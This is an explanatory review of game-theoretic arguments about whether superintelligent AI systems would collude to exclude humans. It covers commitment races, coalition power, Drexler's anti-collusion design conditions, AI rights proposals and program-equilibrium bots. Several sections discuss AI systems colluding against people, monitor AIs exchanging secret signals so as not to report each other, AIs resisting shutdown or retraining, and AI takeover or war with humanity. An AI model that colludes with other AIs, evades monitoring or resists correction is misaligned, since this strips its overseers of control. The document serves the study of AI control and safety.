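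Agents that want only to protect themselves can end up in the same trouble. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems think briefly about game theory and then rewrite themselves to punish bullies. One regards any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution as its threshold. Both solutions are respectable definitions of a fair deal. The Nash solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained.

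Suppose two AI systems, A and B, have 100 units to divide. A can use all of them, B can use at most 50, and neither gets anything without an agreement. The Nash solution gives each system 50, which maximizes the product of their shares. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives A about 67 and B about 33, which is two thirds of the most each could use. If each system has adopted the rule that favours it, A claims 67 and B claims 50, for a total of about 117 units. Each then treats the other's claim as an attempt to exploit it, and they fight.

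One objection is that a superintelligence would see this coming and choose a better commitment. Kokotajlo answers that the agents would all be better off if they learned more before committing, but each gains by committing early, when it knows less. Early AI systems might therefore make such commitments before they are wise enough to avoid them. Humans rarely fight to the end over a principle, but an AI system that can edit its own code could instantly bind itself to do so. Kokotajlo does not predict this will happen by default and isn't certain it is a big problem.

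### Ways out of the race

Yudkowsky thinks commitment races occur only between agents that respond foolishly to commitments. If someone demands $6 of a shared $10, and both get nothing unless they agree, he would accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. The other person then expects slightly less than the $5 from an even split, so demanding more gains them nothing. He would reject a demand for $5.50 only about one time in eleven, so a small disagreement about fairness creates only a small risk of conflict. But the policy deters only someone who learns of it in time. If a party has already committed to demanding $6, believing that others always give in, both will still get nothing about one time in six.

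Others have proposed a waiting period before commitments bind. When it ends, each party sees what the others have done and confirms or withdraws its own commitment. This can lead to new races over the final decision.

The post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* originally relied on a simpler remedy, avoiding any simulation of the other party before committing. Four days after publishing it in April 2025, the author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, but still hoped, more modestly, that the proposal would stop a small overlap between two demands from turning into a disaster.

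DiGiovanni works on safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how parties bargain that leave all of them better off whatever their original strategies were. For example, two systems could agree to bargain as they otherwise would, but to simulate a war if the talks fail and abide by the result. Single combat between champions is a historical precedent for this. In the earlier example, both systems might still demand 60. If the simulated war ended with the two sides equally strong, each could take 50 of an undamaged resource instead of 20 after a real war.

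The parties don't need to agree on what is fair, but other obstacles remain. A system that no longer fears war may demand more, so the other side will want proof that its demands have not risen. The two may also insist on different improvements, which recreates the original problem. DiGiovanni still expects advanced AI systems to use such methods by default, unless they or their developers have made a crude commitment that rules these methods out.

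Both outcomes could be bad for humans. If superintelligences solve the bargaining problem, they can divide the world without us, and if they don't, they may fight a war that humans don't survive.

### Who is worth including

A group needs enough power to win, but each extra member beyond that takes a share of the gains. In a hypothetical example, three AI systems, A, B and C, hold 30, 30 and 20 units of power, and humanity, H, holds the other 20. Any group with at least 51 units can take everything and divide it among its members.

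The smallest winning coalitions, meaning those that would lose if any member left, are AB with 60 units, and ACH and BCH with 70 each. A and C together have only 50, as do B and C.

Now suppose that nobody can enforce a deal that includes humans, because humans can't tell whether the AI systems will keep it. The coalitions with H disappear and only AB is left. A and B share everything. C gets nothing, even if it is perfectly readable and willing to sign any treaty, because A and B don't need C.

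If humans can make enforceable deals, all three coalitions are possible again. One way to measure each party's importance is to have the parties join one at a time in random order and count how often each one brings the total to 51. If H can't make deals, A and B each do so half of the time. If H can, A and B each do so a third of the time, and C and H a sixth of the time each. C therefore gains as much as the humans do from their ability to make deals, since both go from zero to a sixth. This weakens Ruthenis's claim that no AI system would have a reason to include humans, because an AI system that expects the others to leave it out has a strong reason to include them.

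But it doesn't guarantee that humans get anything. Suppose A and B agree to take 50 per cent each. C and H can offer A 60 per cent and keep 20 each. B can then offer C and H 25 each and keep 50, and A can respond by offering B 55. Whatever the division, some winning coalition can agree on another that gives each of its members more. The result depends on who signs a binding deal first, so the parties are in a commitment race again, and humans are likely to be the slowest.

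The distribution of power matters as much as the ability to make deals.

| A, B, C and H | Smallest winning coalitions without humans | Smallest winning coalitions with humans |
|---|---|---|
| 35, 35, 28 and 2 | AB, AC, BC | none |
| 30, 30, 20 and 20 | AB | ACH, BCH |
| 22, 22, 16 and 40 | ABC | AH, BH, CH |
| 20, 20, 10 and 50 | none | AH, BH, CH |

If humans have 40 units, they can be left out only if all three AI systems join the deal, so any one of the systems can block it. If humans have 50, no deal against them can succeed, even if deals with humans can't be enforced. If humans have 2, being able to make enforceable deals doesn't help them, because no coalition needs what they have. Yudkowsky's scenario of twenty superintelligences is closest to this case. The example leaves out much that would matter in practice, such as how well the parties can judge each other's strength, and whether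 A would turn on B once the two had won, as the charge of successive betrayals implies.

### Drexler's case against automatic collusion

In the coalition example, every AI system is free to negotiate. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, thinks designers needn't allow this. In a 2022 essay and in replies collected in *All of Eric Drexler's Comments + Replies*, he disputed the belief that several superintelligent systems would inevitably collude and act as one. The essay is about systems that answer questions at a superintelligent level, some of which might give deceptive answers to pursue their own goals. Drexler lists conditions that make collusion easier or harder, and points out that developers often have ordinary engineering reasons to choose the ones that make it harder.

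| Collusion is easier if | Collusion is harder if | Ordinary reason for the harder condition |
|---|---|---|
| few systems have to join | many have to join | several competing proposals give better answers |
| it works even if some refuse | one refusal exposes it | a variety of critics catch more errors |
| the systems have similar histories and goals | their histories and goals differ | proposing and criticising are opposed tasks |
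| any system can contact any other | messages pass through a few known channels | fewer connections mean fewer unwanted dependencies |
| they meet repeatedly and see each other's actions | each makes a single decision and sees little | an unchanging model gives stable results |
| all of them know these circumstances | they lack this knowledge | each system's training covers only what its task requires |

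Using more AI systems helps expose deception only if the systems differ. If ten critics each had an independent 90 per cent chance of staying silent about a deception, all ten would stay silent only about 35 per cent of the time. If they were copies of one model that reasoned identically, all ten would stay silent 90 per cent of the time. A commenter raised this problem and knew of no way to prevent it. Drexler replied that designers should often treat copies as a single source of information, and should fill roles such as proposer and critic with systems that are not copies.

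The same commenter doubted that anyone could restrict communication between models that run on the internet, where they earn the most money. Another commenter pointed out that dictators keep their inner circles small, because a rebel in a large one can more easily find enough allies for a coup. Drexler replied that such objections miss the point. His essay argues that some arrangements prevent collusion, and examples of arrangements that fail to prevent it can't refute that.

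Yudkowsky replied in the discussion that if twenty entities much smarter than their designers can all do better by cooperating, there is "a certain hubris" in expecting to keep them in mutual defection. In his view, the designers would set up a situation in which defecting looked like the only sensible choice, and the systems would find some way to do something else. He conceded that nobody will prove this, because some possible set of twenty superintelligences would contain a defector. He cared about which systems people could actually produce by training neural networks before the world ended. He thought it possible to keep relatively weak systems from cooperating, but asked how those systems would stop someone else's stronger ones six months later. He also thought it safer to build one system that thinks only about a narrow engineering task than several that must think about each other's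 deceptions.

Drexler answered that the word "superintelligences" is misleading because it suggests that intelligence is a thing, like a mind, rather than a property of systems that perform tasks. A language model learns to predict text and can simulate many different agents, but it need not be an agent with its own plans. Drexler (2025), in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, argues that people expect otherwise because every intelligence they have known evolved biologically. Yudkowsky had asked what would flip the table. Drexler proposed "reinforcing the table and bolting it to the floor" by using weaker systems to design and build defences against stronger ones in advance, with far more physical resources than any later attacker could gather.

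Drexler is right that collusion does not follow from intelligence alone, and Yudkowsky did not give enough support for a claim about every possible arrangement. But the people who have to maintain Drexler's conditions would often benefit from relaxing them, because systems with long memories and open communication are more useful. The conditions also apply only to systems that humans still design and run. Once twenty superintelligences with their own goals are at large and can read each other's code, humans can no longer limit what they know or whom they contact.

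### Allies among the AI systems

Even AI systems that are free to act might not unite against humans. A commenter on *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argued that systems partly aligned with humans would form a natural coalition because they share a concern for humanity, while the rest would share only an enemy. The commenter compared the two sides to the Allies and the Axis in the Second World War. Ruthenis, who wrote the essay, accepted that this argument was stronger than the one the essay set out to refute.

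Reading each other's code could help such a coalition by letting partly aligned systems find each other. Their flaws might also cancel out. For example, one system might want to preserve humans but remove their capacity for pleasure, while another might want to preserve them and increase it. A natural compromise is to preserve humans and leave that capacity unchanged.

The historical comparison is weaker than it looks, because the Soviet Union did much of the fighting against Germany, so democratic values did not unite the winning side. Democracies today also trade with autocracies when they expect to gain. In the coalition example, a partly aligned A could join humans and the two would still be one unit short. They would need C, which might care nothing for humans but would have a reason to join because it would otherwise get nothing. Humans would also have to decide which system to support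 without being able to read either A's or B's code, and B could claim to be their friend as convincingly as A.

AI systems with different goals can still have more reason to help each other than to help us. For example, two systems might each value owning the universe at 1, and value both the other's owning it and being switched off by humans at 0. Removing the humans and tossing a coin for the universe is worth 0.5 to each, so they have a reason to cooperate. The coin toss would be worth no more than being switched off only if their goals were exactly opposed, so that each valued the other's victory at −1. Yudkowsky thought that building two systems with exactly opposed goals would take far more control over their goals than anyone has.

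AI systems gain from a deal against humans because humans could switch them off. If humans lose that ability, the systems no longer need each other for protection, and their rivalry matters more. But humans would also be less useful as allies, and the systems may still prefer a settlement to a war that destroys part of what they are fighting over.

The AI systems can therefore have different goals, but the exclusion argument holds only if the systems that matter want more resources badly enough to take them from us. A system that cares only about finishing a task, or that values a small, safe share almost as much as the whole universe, gains little from the deal.

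A deal against humans also requires every party to be nearly indifferent to them. If twenty equally powerful systems divide the universe and one of them cares about people, that system can use its 5 per cent share for them, or give up part of it in exchange for the Earth. Humans could then survive without being a party to the deal. If each system had an independent 5 per cent chance of caring enough to do this, there would be about a 64 per cent chance that at least one did. But systems from a few companies with similar training methods would not be independent, and a flaw that made one of them indifferent to humans might well be present in all of them.

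## Could humans take part without reading the code themselves?

If humans want to be parties to a deal, and not just hope that one of the AI systems cares about them, they need a way to make commitments and to rely on the commitments of others. They cannot read a superintelligence's weights, but they might have an AI system make deals for them, or accept proofs that a machine has checked. They might also do without inspection and rely on law, trade and collateral, as people do with each other.

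### AI representatives

In Tennenholtz's model of program equilibrium, the players are people who write their programs in advance, and only the programs have to act at machine speed. A person who submits DupocBot gets the same payoff as a superintelligence that submits it. According to Duclaux and colleagues, the theory's founders meant it to model commitments among human institutions as well as software.

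An AI representative is an AI system that negotiates or verifies on behalf of a human or a human institution. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner expect such systems in ordinary business, such as an agent with access to someone's bank account or one that negotiates a company's supply contracts. They point out that general kindness is not what the owner needs, since the banking agent should not give money away without permission and the negotiating agent should not split the difference when a better deal is available.

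Soares and Ruthenis doubt that humans could trust a representative able to deal with superintelligences. People would have to verify its values to know that it would bargain faithfully, and Ruthenis argues that people who could do that would "just build an aligned AGI directly" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with broadly human abilities). Soares adds that it is harder to tell whether a system would honour a bargain than whether it would give people good things unconditionally.

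The claim that verifying a representative is as hard as alignment is convincing for a general agent, but not for a program like DupocBot. Anyone can read DupocBot's few lines and see why it never cooperates with a defector, however intelligent the defector is. They can do this without knowing anything about the opponent or how to build an aligned AI.

DupocBot lacks judgement. It chooses between two actions in a game that someone else has defined. A real negotiator has to decide what to ask for, notice when a clause is worthless, and respond to offers its owner never foresaw. Each of these abilities makes a negotiator more like a general agent and harder to verify.

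People could get some of the benefits of both a general agent and a program by having the agent write the program and letting only the program make commitments. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's experiments work this way. A language model describes its strategy in prose, then turns it into a Python program that plays the game. They note that people can inspect and test such code, and in some cases formally verify it, which they can't do with a network's weights. A dishonest model could still hide a flaw in the program, as their deceptive agents tried to do, but hiding a flaw in a short, fixed text that critics can examine is harder than hiding an intention among billions of weights.

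The other parties must also know that the program controls what its owner has promised. Attestation could show them which program is running, and a court or a bank could give that program control of the money.

### Unequal representatives

If every person had an equally capable and loyal representative, people might keep roughly the share of influence they started with, because each representative could copy any strategy that worked for the others. But the superintelligences would negotiate for themselves, and humans might trust only much weaker systems to negotiate for them.

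Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's test of how well models read code gives an idea of how much could be lost this way. In the standard Prisoner's Dilemma, a partner has reason to cooperate only if the other side's reader is right more than two-thirds of the time. The table applies this threshold to three models' scores on code with meaningless names.

| Model that reads for the human side | Accuracy | Partner expects from cooperating | Partner expects from defecting |
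|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 84.2% | 1.53 | 0.47 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 68.9% | 1.07 | 0.93 |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 65.6% | 0.97 | 1.03 |

A self-interested partner would deal honestly with a person who used either of the first two models and cheat a person who used Qwen. GPT-4.1 Nano and Qwen differ by only 3.3 percentage points, but that is enough to change whether there is a deal. All three models are now old, and a superintelligence would write programs that are much harder to judge than these. A representative that demands a proof, as DupocBot does, avoids being cheated, but it gets no deal if it can't find the proof.

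### Checked proofs

The other party wants the representative's cooperation, so it can supply the proof, and the representative only has to check it. This also helps with another of Ruthenis's worries, that a superintelligence asked to help with verification would hand over something that only looked like a solution. A false proof is much harder to pass off, because a simple program can check every step.

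People can rely on a proof written in Lean, the language Duclaux and colleagues used, without reading it. Lean's checking program, the kernel, applies fixed rules to each step, regardless of who wrote the proof or why. Just reading through the roughly 159,000 lines Duclaux and colleagues wrote, at one line a second, would take a person about 44 hours.

AI agents wrote most of those lines over about two months, and Duclaux and colleagues trusted nothing the agents wrote until the kernel had accepted it. The researchers designed the definitions and theorem statements themselves. Apart from Lean and an existing library of mathematical logic, the results depend only on ten definitions, which a reader can examine without following the proofs.

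Humans could use a proof checker in a deal with a superintelligence. Suppose the superintelligence offers to write the program that will control a shared fund, and humans insist on a proof that the program never pays out without a valid human signature. Finding the proof might take great ingenuity, but humans only have to run the checker. A superintelligence that wanted to cheat them would have to find a bug in the checker, and they could guard against that by using several checkers written by different people.

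A proof covers only the formal statement it proves. In Duclaux and colleagues' proof system, "cooperate" and "defect" are interchangeable symbols, and the programs don't refer to payoffs. A proof that a system will "cooperate" is therefore no use to humans until someone has connected that symbol to behavior they want.

There is no agreed formal statement of "this system will treat humans well", whereas mathematicians usually agree on what a conjecture says long before anyone proves it. Simple attempts at such a statement fail. A system could satisfy "the human population never falls" by keeping everyone sedated. "Nobody is ever worse off than today" depends on what counts as worse off, and on who decides. Soares gives the example of asking an AI for diamonds. Even the definition "four carbon atoms bound in a tetrahedral pattern" leaves too much open, and what people want is far harder to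 define than a diamond.

A theorem about what a system will do to people also needs a mathematical description of the world, and the kernel can't check whether that description is true. Humans might ask an AI to write the theorem's statement for them, but if the statement subtly differed from what they meant, the kernel would still accept a proof of it.

Proofs are most useful for narrow terms of an agreement, such as who can authorise a payment or whether a program stops when it receives a signed order. They also work best for programs written to be easy to verify, which excludes today's neural networks. Such guarantees could protect particular assets, but they would not stop a superintelligence from doing harm in ways they don't cover.

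### Salib and Goldstein's case for AI rights

Most people who sign a contract know little about how the other party thinks. They rely on the courts and on the other party's wish to keep doing business. Salib and Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026) that the same arrangement could keep the peace between humans and AI systems with conflicting goals.

The argument starts from current law, under which an AI system is the property of the company that made it. An AI whose goals overlap with its owner's by 40 per cent is worth much less to the owner than a replacement whose goals overlap by 80 per cent, so the owner has a strong reason to switch it off or retrain it. The AI has a strong reason to resist, since either would prevent it from achieving its goals. If it resists, the government will probably side with the company, so the AI has reason to treat humans in general as opponents.

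Salib and Goldstein model this as a game in which each side can attack or ignore the other. For humans, attacking includes shutting the AI down, retraining it or taking total control of it. Each side has reason to disable the other permanently, because otherwise the other might recover and strike back. In the table, the first number is the humans' payoff.

| | AIs attack | AIs ignore |
|---|---|---|
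| **Humans attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **Humans ignore** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, so both sides attack and get 1,000, although each would have got 3,000 in peace.

Salib and Goldstein argue that threatening AIs with legal punishment would do little, because AIs already expect humans to switch them off. A right not to be shut down arbitrarily would not be enough either, because humans can't credibly promise to respect it as AIs become more capable, and it makes AIs better off only by making humans worse off. The two sides also can't rely on a contract not to attack each other, because after a breach there might be nobody left to sue.

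They recommend giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as the law already does for corporations. Humans and AIs could then make many small deals that courts can enforce. For example, humans might provide computing power that an AI can use for its own goals, in exchange for a cure for a cancer. Both sides gain from each deal, and an attack would permanently end the deals.

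Some invented numbers show how this changes the game. Suppose each side gains 100 a year from trade in peacetime, and the chance of trade continuing for another year is always r. Each side can then expect a total of 100/(1 − r) from trade. Attacking a peaceful opponent brings 2,000 more than peace without trade, so peace is better if r is more than 0.95. If r is 0.96, trade is worth 2,500 and the AI does better to stay peaceful. If the AI expects to need humans for only a few more years and r is 0.8, trade is worth only 500 and the AI does better to attack.

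Even when r is high, mutual attack is still an equilibrium, because a side that expects an attack gets 1,000 by attacking and 0 by waiting. Trade makes peace possible, but each side must also expect the other to choose it. Salib and Goldstein think the law can help with this too, by giving everyone the same idea of the peaceful arrangement.

*Consider granting AIs freedom* adds that legal rights would give AIs less reason to hide what they want. An AI at the mercy of its owner has reason to pretend to share the owner's goals. An AI protected by law could negotiate openly, and humans would learn something about its goals without reading its weights.

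The model does not require the AIs to be friendly, but it does assume some room for agreement. In AXRP's *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025), Salib explains that the AIs' goals overlap only partly with human goals. The model also treats all AIs as a single player, so it takes the conclusion of the exclusion argument, that AIs will act together, as its starting point. Salib and Goldstein use it to examine whether humans can still live with them. Their answer applies to AIs of what they call moderate power, a wide range around human capability. They accept that some systems may be so strong that they need nothing from humans and risk nothing by attacking them.

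### Why the two sides might fight anyway

Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies a standard theory of war to the same conflict. War destroys resources, so both sides would normally prefer some peaceful division of them to fighting. An explanation of a war therefore has to show why the two sides failed to agree on such a division.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that humans and AIs are dividing 100 units. In a war, each side would have an even chance of winning all 100 but would lose 10 by fighting, whether it won or not. Each can therefore expect 40 from war, so both would do better with any division that gives each of them more than 40. Goldstein gives three reasons why they might fail to agree on such a division.

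One obstacle to a peace deal is that humans and AIs may disagree about who would win a war. If the AIs put their chance of victory at 70 per cent, they will insist on at least 60 per cent of what is at stake. If humans put the AIs' chance at 40 per cent, they will offer at most 50. Goldstein expects such disagreements to be common, because AI capabilities are hard to measure, people can't interpret AI systems well, and nobody has fought such a war before. So even a peace that rests on deterrence requires each side to know a good deal about the other's strength, though not its intentions.

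Another is that power may shift. Suppose everyone knows that the AIs' chance of winning will rise from 50 to 90 per cent next year. The AIs will then demand at least 80, which leaves humans with no more than 20. Humans can expect 40 by fighting now, so they have a reason to attack before then. The AIs could prevent this by committing now to accept less later, but humans would have to know whether the AIs would keep that promise once they were strong. This is the same problem as in Soares's argument about releasing an AI.

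The last is a lack of natural limits. Human enemies have sometimes agreed to spare cities or civilians, or to keep a war within certain borders. This is easier when both sides have such things to lose. AIs might have no civilians, cities or territory, so it would be hard to agree on a rule that spared something on each side.

Goldstein proposes measuring AI capabilities more carefully, capping how fast they grow, and making AI systems more similar to humans, perhaps by giving them territory. AIs could also take part in democratic politics, either as citizens of existing countries or in a state of their own. A cap on growth would do most to preserve peace, because it keeps the balance of power from shifting while humans and AIs bargain, but it works only if humans can impose it on every developer.

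### Deals with present AI systems

Humans have more power than AIs today, so some researchers want to start making deals with AIs now. Developers sometimes use an AI they don't trust to monitor another, and the two may have a secret signal by which they agree not to report each other. Redwood Research suggests paying a scheming AI to reveal such signals, among other things. This bears on the exclusion argument because humans would be competing with the other AI for the paid AI's cooperation, and could win if they offered more.

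Redwood Research thinks deals are most useful with an AI that acts strategically, would otherwise consistently sabotage safety work, and is unlikely to take over or to build a successor that shares its goals and could take over. Developers must be able to teach the AI about the deal in a way that leads it to keep its side, and the AI must trust them at least enough to believe the offer is not an elaborate lie.

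The AI needs some assurance that humans will pay. Salib and Goldstein would let AIs sue, but that requires a change in the law. *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* describes a way to provide this assurance under existing law. The party making the promise, such as an AI lab, signs ordinary contracts with several people the AI has reason to trust. If the lab breaks its promise, those people can sue it in their own names. The AI has to trust these people and believe that courts will protect their rights, but it doesn't have to trust the lab or expect a human court to side with an AI against humans. The essay suggests choosing people from several countries so that the AI doesn't depend on one legal system. By the essay's own account, the plan would fail if a catastrophe or a seizure of power destroyed the legal system.

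Humans also need assurance, and can ask for a deposit. In the standard Prisoner's Dilemma, a player gains 1 by defecting against a cooperator. An AI that has a chance d of being caught, and would then lose a deposit worth D, does better to cooperate if d × D is more than 1. Humans can make up for poor monitoring by asking for a larger deposit. If they detect only half of all breaches, it must be worth more than 2. But a larger deposit also gives the AI more to lose if humans falsely accuse it to keep the money, so both sides would want a third party to hold the deposit.

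The two sides can also exchange things in stages. If each side has 1,000 units to deliver and they take turns delivering 10 at a time, neither can gain much more than 10 by cheating, since the other will stop. The usual weakness is the last delivery, after which there is nothing left to withhold. A less obvious weakness is that some goods shift the balance of power when they are delivered. Humans could safely trade works of art for cures for diseases, but in Salib and Goldstein's example they give computing power, which an AI could use to become strong enough that it no longer needs to trade.

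### When an AI is strong enough to ignore punishment

Each of these methods depends on the AI losing something if it breaks an agreement. Suppose an AI that turns on humans either takes everything or ends up with nothing, while peace gives it a share of everything. If it values resources in proportion to their amount, it prefers peace when that share is larger than its chance of winning. An AI with a 1 per cent chance of winning would therefore prefer peace if it got just over 1 per cent, while one with a 99.9 per cent chance would need more than 99.9 per cent.

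*Agenda*, a proposal for infrastructure for trading with partially misaligned AIs, describes that last case. A superhuman AI estimates that it has a 99.9 per cent chance of taking over and offers to leave humans 0.1 per cent of the reachable universe if they don't resist. The proposal calls this a catastrophic failure of alignment but says humans should prefer the deal to a fight they would almost certainly lose. That is true if the AI keeps the deal, but once it has the other 99.9 per cent, humans can no longer punish it for taking the rest. The offer is worth something only if humans have another reason to believe it, which again requires being able to tell whether the AI will keep its word.

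Humans might be safe even from an AI they couldn't punish if it gained more by trading with them than by taking what they have. Salib and Goldstein expect trade to remain more profitable for the AI for longer than most people think, because of comparative advantage. Suppose an AI can use an hour of computing time either to produce 1,000 units of something it values or to maintain ten server racks, while a person can maintain one rack in an hour. The AI is ten times faster, but it gives up 100 units for each rack it maintains. It therefore gains by paying a person to maintain a rack, as long as it gives up less than 100 units' worth in payment.

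The AI can therefore gain more by trading with humans than by ignoring them, but it might gain even more by robbing them. If it could produce 200 units with the land and energy that keep the person alive for that hour, it would gain more by taking those resources than by trading. It could also build more machines to maintain the racks, which would make the person's work less valuable to it.

Thompson (2025) is more optimistic, arguing that even a superintelligence intent on acquiring resources would not take everything "under surprisingly weak conditions". Thompson gives three cases, all from the economics of how rulers treat their subjects. If humans can flee from one superintelligence to another, competition for them limits what each can take. If a single superintelligence rules everyone, it benefits from whatever humans produce, so it has reason to tax them without ruining them. If a superintelligence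 has no long-term interest in humans, they can still withhold their future output, which gives it a reason to trade.

Thompson's argument about competition is the most vulnerable to the exclusion argument. Superintelligences that could verify deals with each other could agree not to compete for humans, just as shops can agree not to undercut each other. The other two cases don't depend on rivalry, but they require human output to be worth more to a superintelligence than what it could produce itself with the same resources. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares deny that humans will be capable enough to be worth including in trade or treaties.

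Finally, AIs might respect human property to protect their own. In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive asks why the other 49 states don't take Alaska's wealth, about $1 trillion excluding federal property. They could change the constitution to allow it, and would easily win a civil war. Part of the reason is that other Americans care about Alaskans. But Guive thinks the main reason is that nobody would trust property rights afterwards and the economy would collapse, as Russia's did when the Bolsheviks nationalised industry and seized crops between 1918 and 1921. Similarly, a weaker AI that saw stronger ones rob humans might fear that they would rob it too.

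Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a society can have firm property rights without extending them to everyone. Humans respected each other's property but not that of dodo birds, and until fairly recently they often did not respect the property of people from other cultures either. Robbing an outsider does not have to alarm the people who have property rights, if they know who is covered.

AIs that could read each other's code would find such a line easier to draw. Alaska's neighbours have to judge from past conduct whether their own property is safe, so they have reason to object when the government robs anyone. Instead of relying on precedent, AIs that can verify each other could prove that they will never rob a party to their agreement, and then take what humans own without giving the other parties a reason to worry.

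## Would being readable decide who is included?

AIs that robbed humans while respecting each other's property would need some test of who counts as a party to their deal. Soares and Yudkowsky argue that humans would be left out because they cannot tell whether a superintelligence will keep its word, which suggests a test of who can read others rather than who can be read. A superintelligence could probably read humans quite well, and humans could make this easier by leaving a decision to a short program. Humans could join a deal that way if being readable were enough. If being readable were required, a superintelligence that no other could read would be excluded, however powerful it was.

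### How programs treat a trusting partner

A program that always cooperates is a simple model of a human who trusts a superintelligence without being able to check it. No program is easier to read, because its code contains a single instruction, but other programs differ widely in how they treat it.

| Program | When it cooperates | What it does to an unconditional cooperator |
|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | the opponent's text matches its own | defects |
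| FairBot and DupocBot | they can prove that the opponent cooperates with them | cooperate |
| TitForTatBot | the opponent cooperates with an unconditional cooperator | cooperates |
| DBot | the opponent defects against an unconditional defector | defects |
| EBot | the opponent defects against an unconditional defector, and cooperates with an unconditional cooperator or with EBot | defects |
| PrudentBot | it can prove that the opponent cooperates with it and defects against an unconditional defector | defects |

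CliqueBot defects against the unconditional cooperator, as it does against everything except its own copy. DBot, EBot and PrudentBot defect against it because of how it treats defectors. They check this in every opponent, since a program that cooperates even with a defector will cooperate with them whatever they do. Each of them gets 3 from the unconditional cooperator, whose owner gets −1. DBot's check is so crude that it also cooperates with the unconditional defector, because that program defects against other defectors. DBot's owner gets −1 as a result.

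Mathematics alone can't settle how a program should treat outsiders, because the best treatment depends on which other programs it will meet. Barasz and colleagues studied programs that act only on what they can prove about their opponents' behaviour. If two such programs ever behave differently, there is another that cooperates with one and defects against the other. For example, their TrollBot cooperates only with opponents that it can prove would cooperate with an unconditional defector, so it rewards the trust that PrudentBot exploits. They don't expect anyone to meet a TrollBot in practice.

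### PrudentBot

Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot because they thought FairBot wasted an opportunity by taking 2 from an unconditional cooperator when it could have had 3. PrudentBot cooperates with an opponent X only if both of these are true:

- Peano Arithmetic proves that X cooperates with PrudentBot.
- Peano Arithmetic, with the added axiom that Peano Arithmetic is consistent, proves that X defects against an unconditional defector.

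Requiring X to cooperate with PrudentBot protects PrudentBot's owner from exploitation, as in FairBot. Requiring X to defect against the defector tests whether X's cooperation depends on how others behave. An unconditional cooperator fails this test, so PrudentBot defects against it.

FairBot passes the test because it can find no proof that the defector will cooperate, and so defects against it. So PrudentBot, like FairBot, cooperates in their game exactly when there is a proof that the other program cooperates with it. Two FairBots are in the same position, and by Löb's theorem both programs cooperate in both cases. PrudentBot also defects against the defector, so by the same reasoning it cooperates with a copy of itself.

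PrudentBot needs the extra axiom to prove that a search has failed. If Peano Arithmetic were inconsistent, it would prove every statement, including that the defector cooperates, and FairBot would then cooperate with the defector. So to prove that FairBot defects against the defector, PrudentBot must assume that Peano Arithmetic is consistent, which Peano Arithmetic cannot prove. Without the axiom, PrudentBot could not cooperate even with a copy of itself.

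PrudentBot's check on how its opponent treats someone else is essential. Barasz and colleagues proved that no program of their type can cooperate with FairBot and defect against an unconditional cooperator if it looks only at how its opponent treats the program itself, because both opponents provably cooperate with it. A human who wanted PrudentBot's cooperation would therefore have to be reliably friendly and also refuse to cooperate with defectors, which requires recognising them. So being readable is not enough to win over PrudentBot, and Soares says humans lack the ability to recognise defectors.

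Barasz and colleagues defend exploiting unconditional cooperators with a joke about the common cold. Suppose you have a cold and are deciding whether to go out and infect your friends. The virus could have mutated into something that put you in hospital, where it would have had a small chance of starting a full outbreak, but it almost never does this. Formally, you are in a Prisoner's Dilemma with a virus that always cooperates, yet nobody feels obliged to cooperate in return by spreading it. Many things can look like cooperators in this sense, and people rightly ignore most of them.

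They add that it might be worth negotiating with a virus if it could predict its host's behaviour and mutate accordingly. And if you cared about viruses as much as about your friends, the payoffs would no longer form a Prisoner's Dilemma. They write that both points apply far more to humans than to viruses. But a trusting human is still in the virus's position when facing a superintelligence that doesn't care about humans and whose behaviour they cannot predict.

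### Whether exploiting the harmless pays

A program that exploits an unconditional cooperator may lose partners if other programs can see that it does so. This happened in the populations that Duclaux and colleagues simulated with their main library of eight programs. In some, only DupocBot survived. In most, it survived alongside the unconditional cooperator and TitForTatBot, and every program that exploited the unconditional cooperator died out. The table shows what each program earns against these three.

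| Program | Against the unconditional cooperator | Against TitForTatBot | Against DupocBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperator | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| TitForTatBot | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| DupocBot | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Unconditional defector | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| DBot | 3 | −1 | −1 |
| EBot | 3 | −1 | −1 |

TitForTatBot defects against any program that exploits the unconditional cooperator, which is why DBot and EBot lose to it. DupocBot ignores how its opponents play against other programs. DBot and EBot lose to it because it can't prove that they cooperate with it, even though they do. This assumes that proofs of a failed search are too long for DupocBot to find. If it could find them, DBot and EBot would earn 2.

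The unconditional cooperators survive only because of the other programs around them. In a population of only unconditional cooperators, the unconditional defector, DBot or EBot could spread. No program in the library earns more against DupocBot than DupocBot does.

PrudentBot was not in the library, but a rough calculation shows how it might fare. Ignore limits on proof length and suppose that a few PrudentBots join a population in which a share c are unconditional cooperators, a share t are TitForTatBots and the rest are DupocBots. PrudentBot gets 3 from each unconditional cooperator and 2 from each DupocBot. TitForTatBot defects against it because of how it treats unconditional cooperators, and PrudentBot defects in return, so both get 0. The programs already there earn an average of 2. PrudentBot earns more than that if

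c > 2t.

If 30 per cent are unconditional cooperators and 10 per cent are TitForTatBots, PrudentBot averages 2.1 and spreads. If 20 per cent are TitForTatBots, it averages 1.9 and declines.

Punishing exploiters also lowers the punisher's own payoff. TitForTatBot gets 0 from PrudentBot, while DupocBot, which tolerates the exploitation, gets 2, so DupocBot does better once the population includes PrudentBots. An AI that shunned other AIs for robbing humans would face the same problem, because it would give up useful partners to protect someone else.

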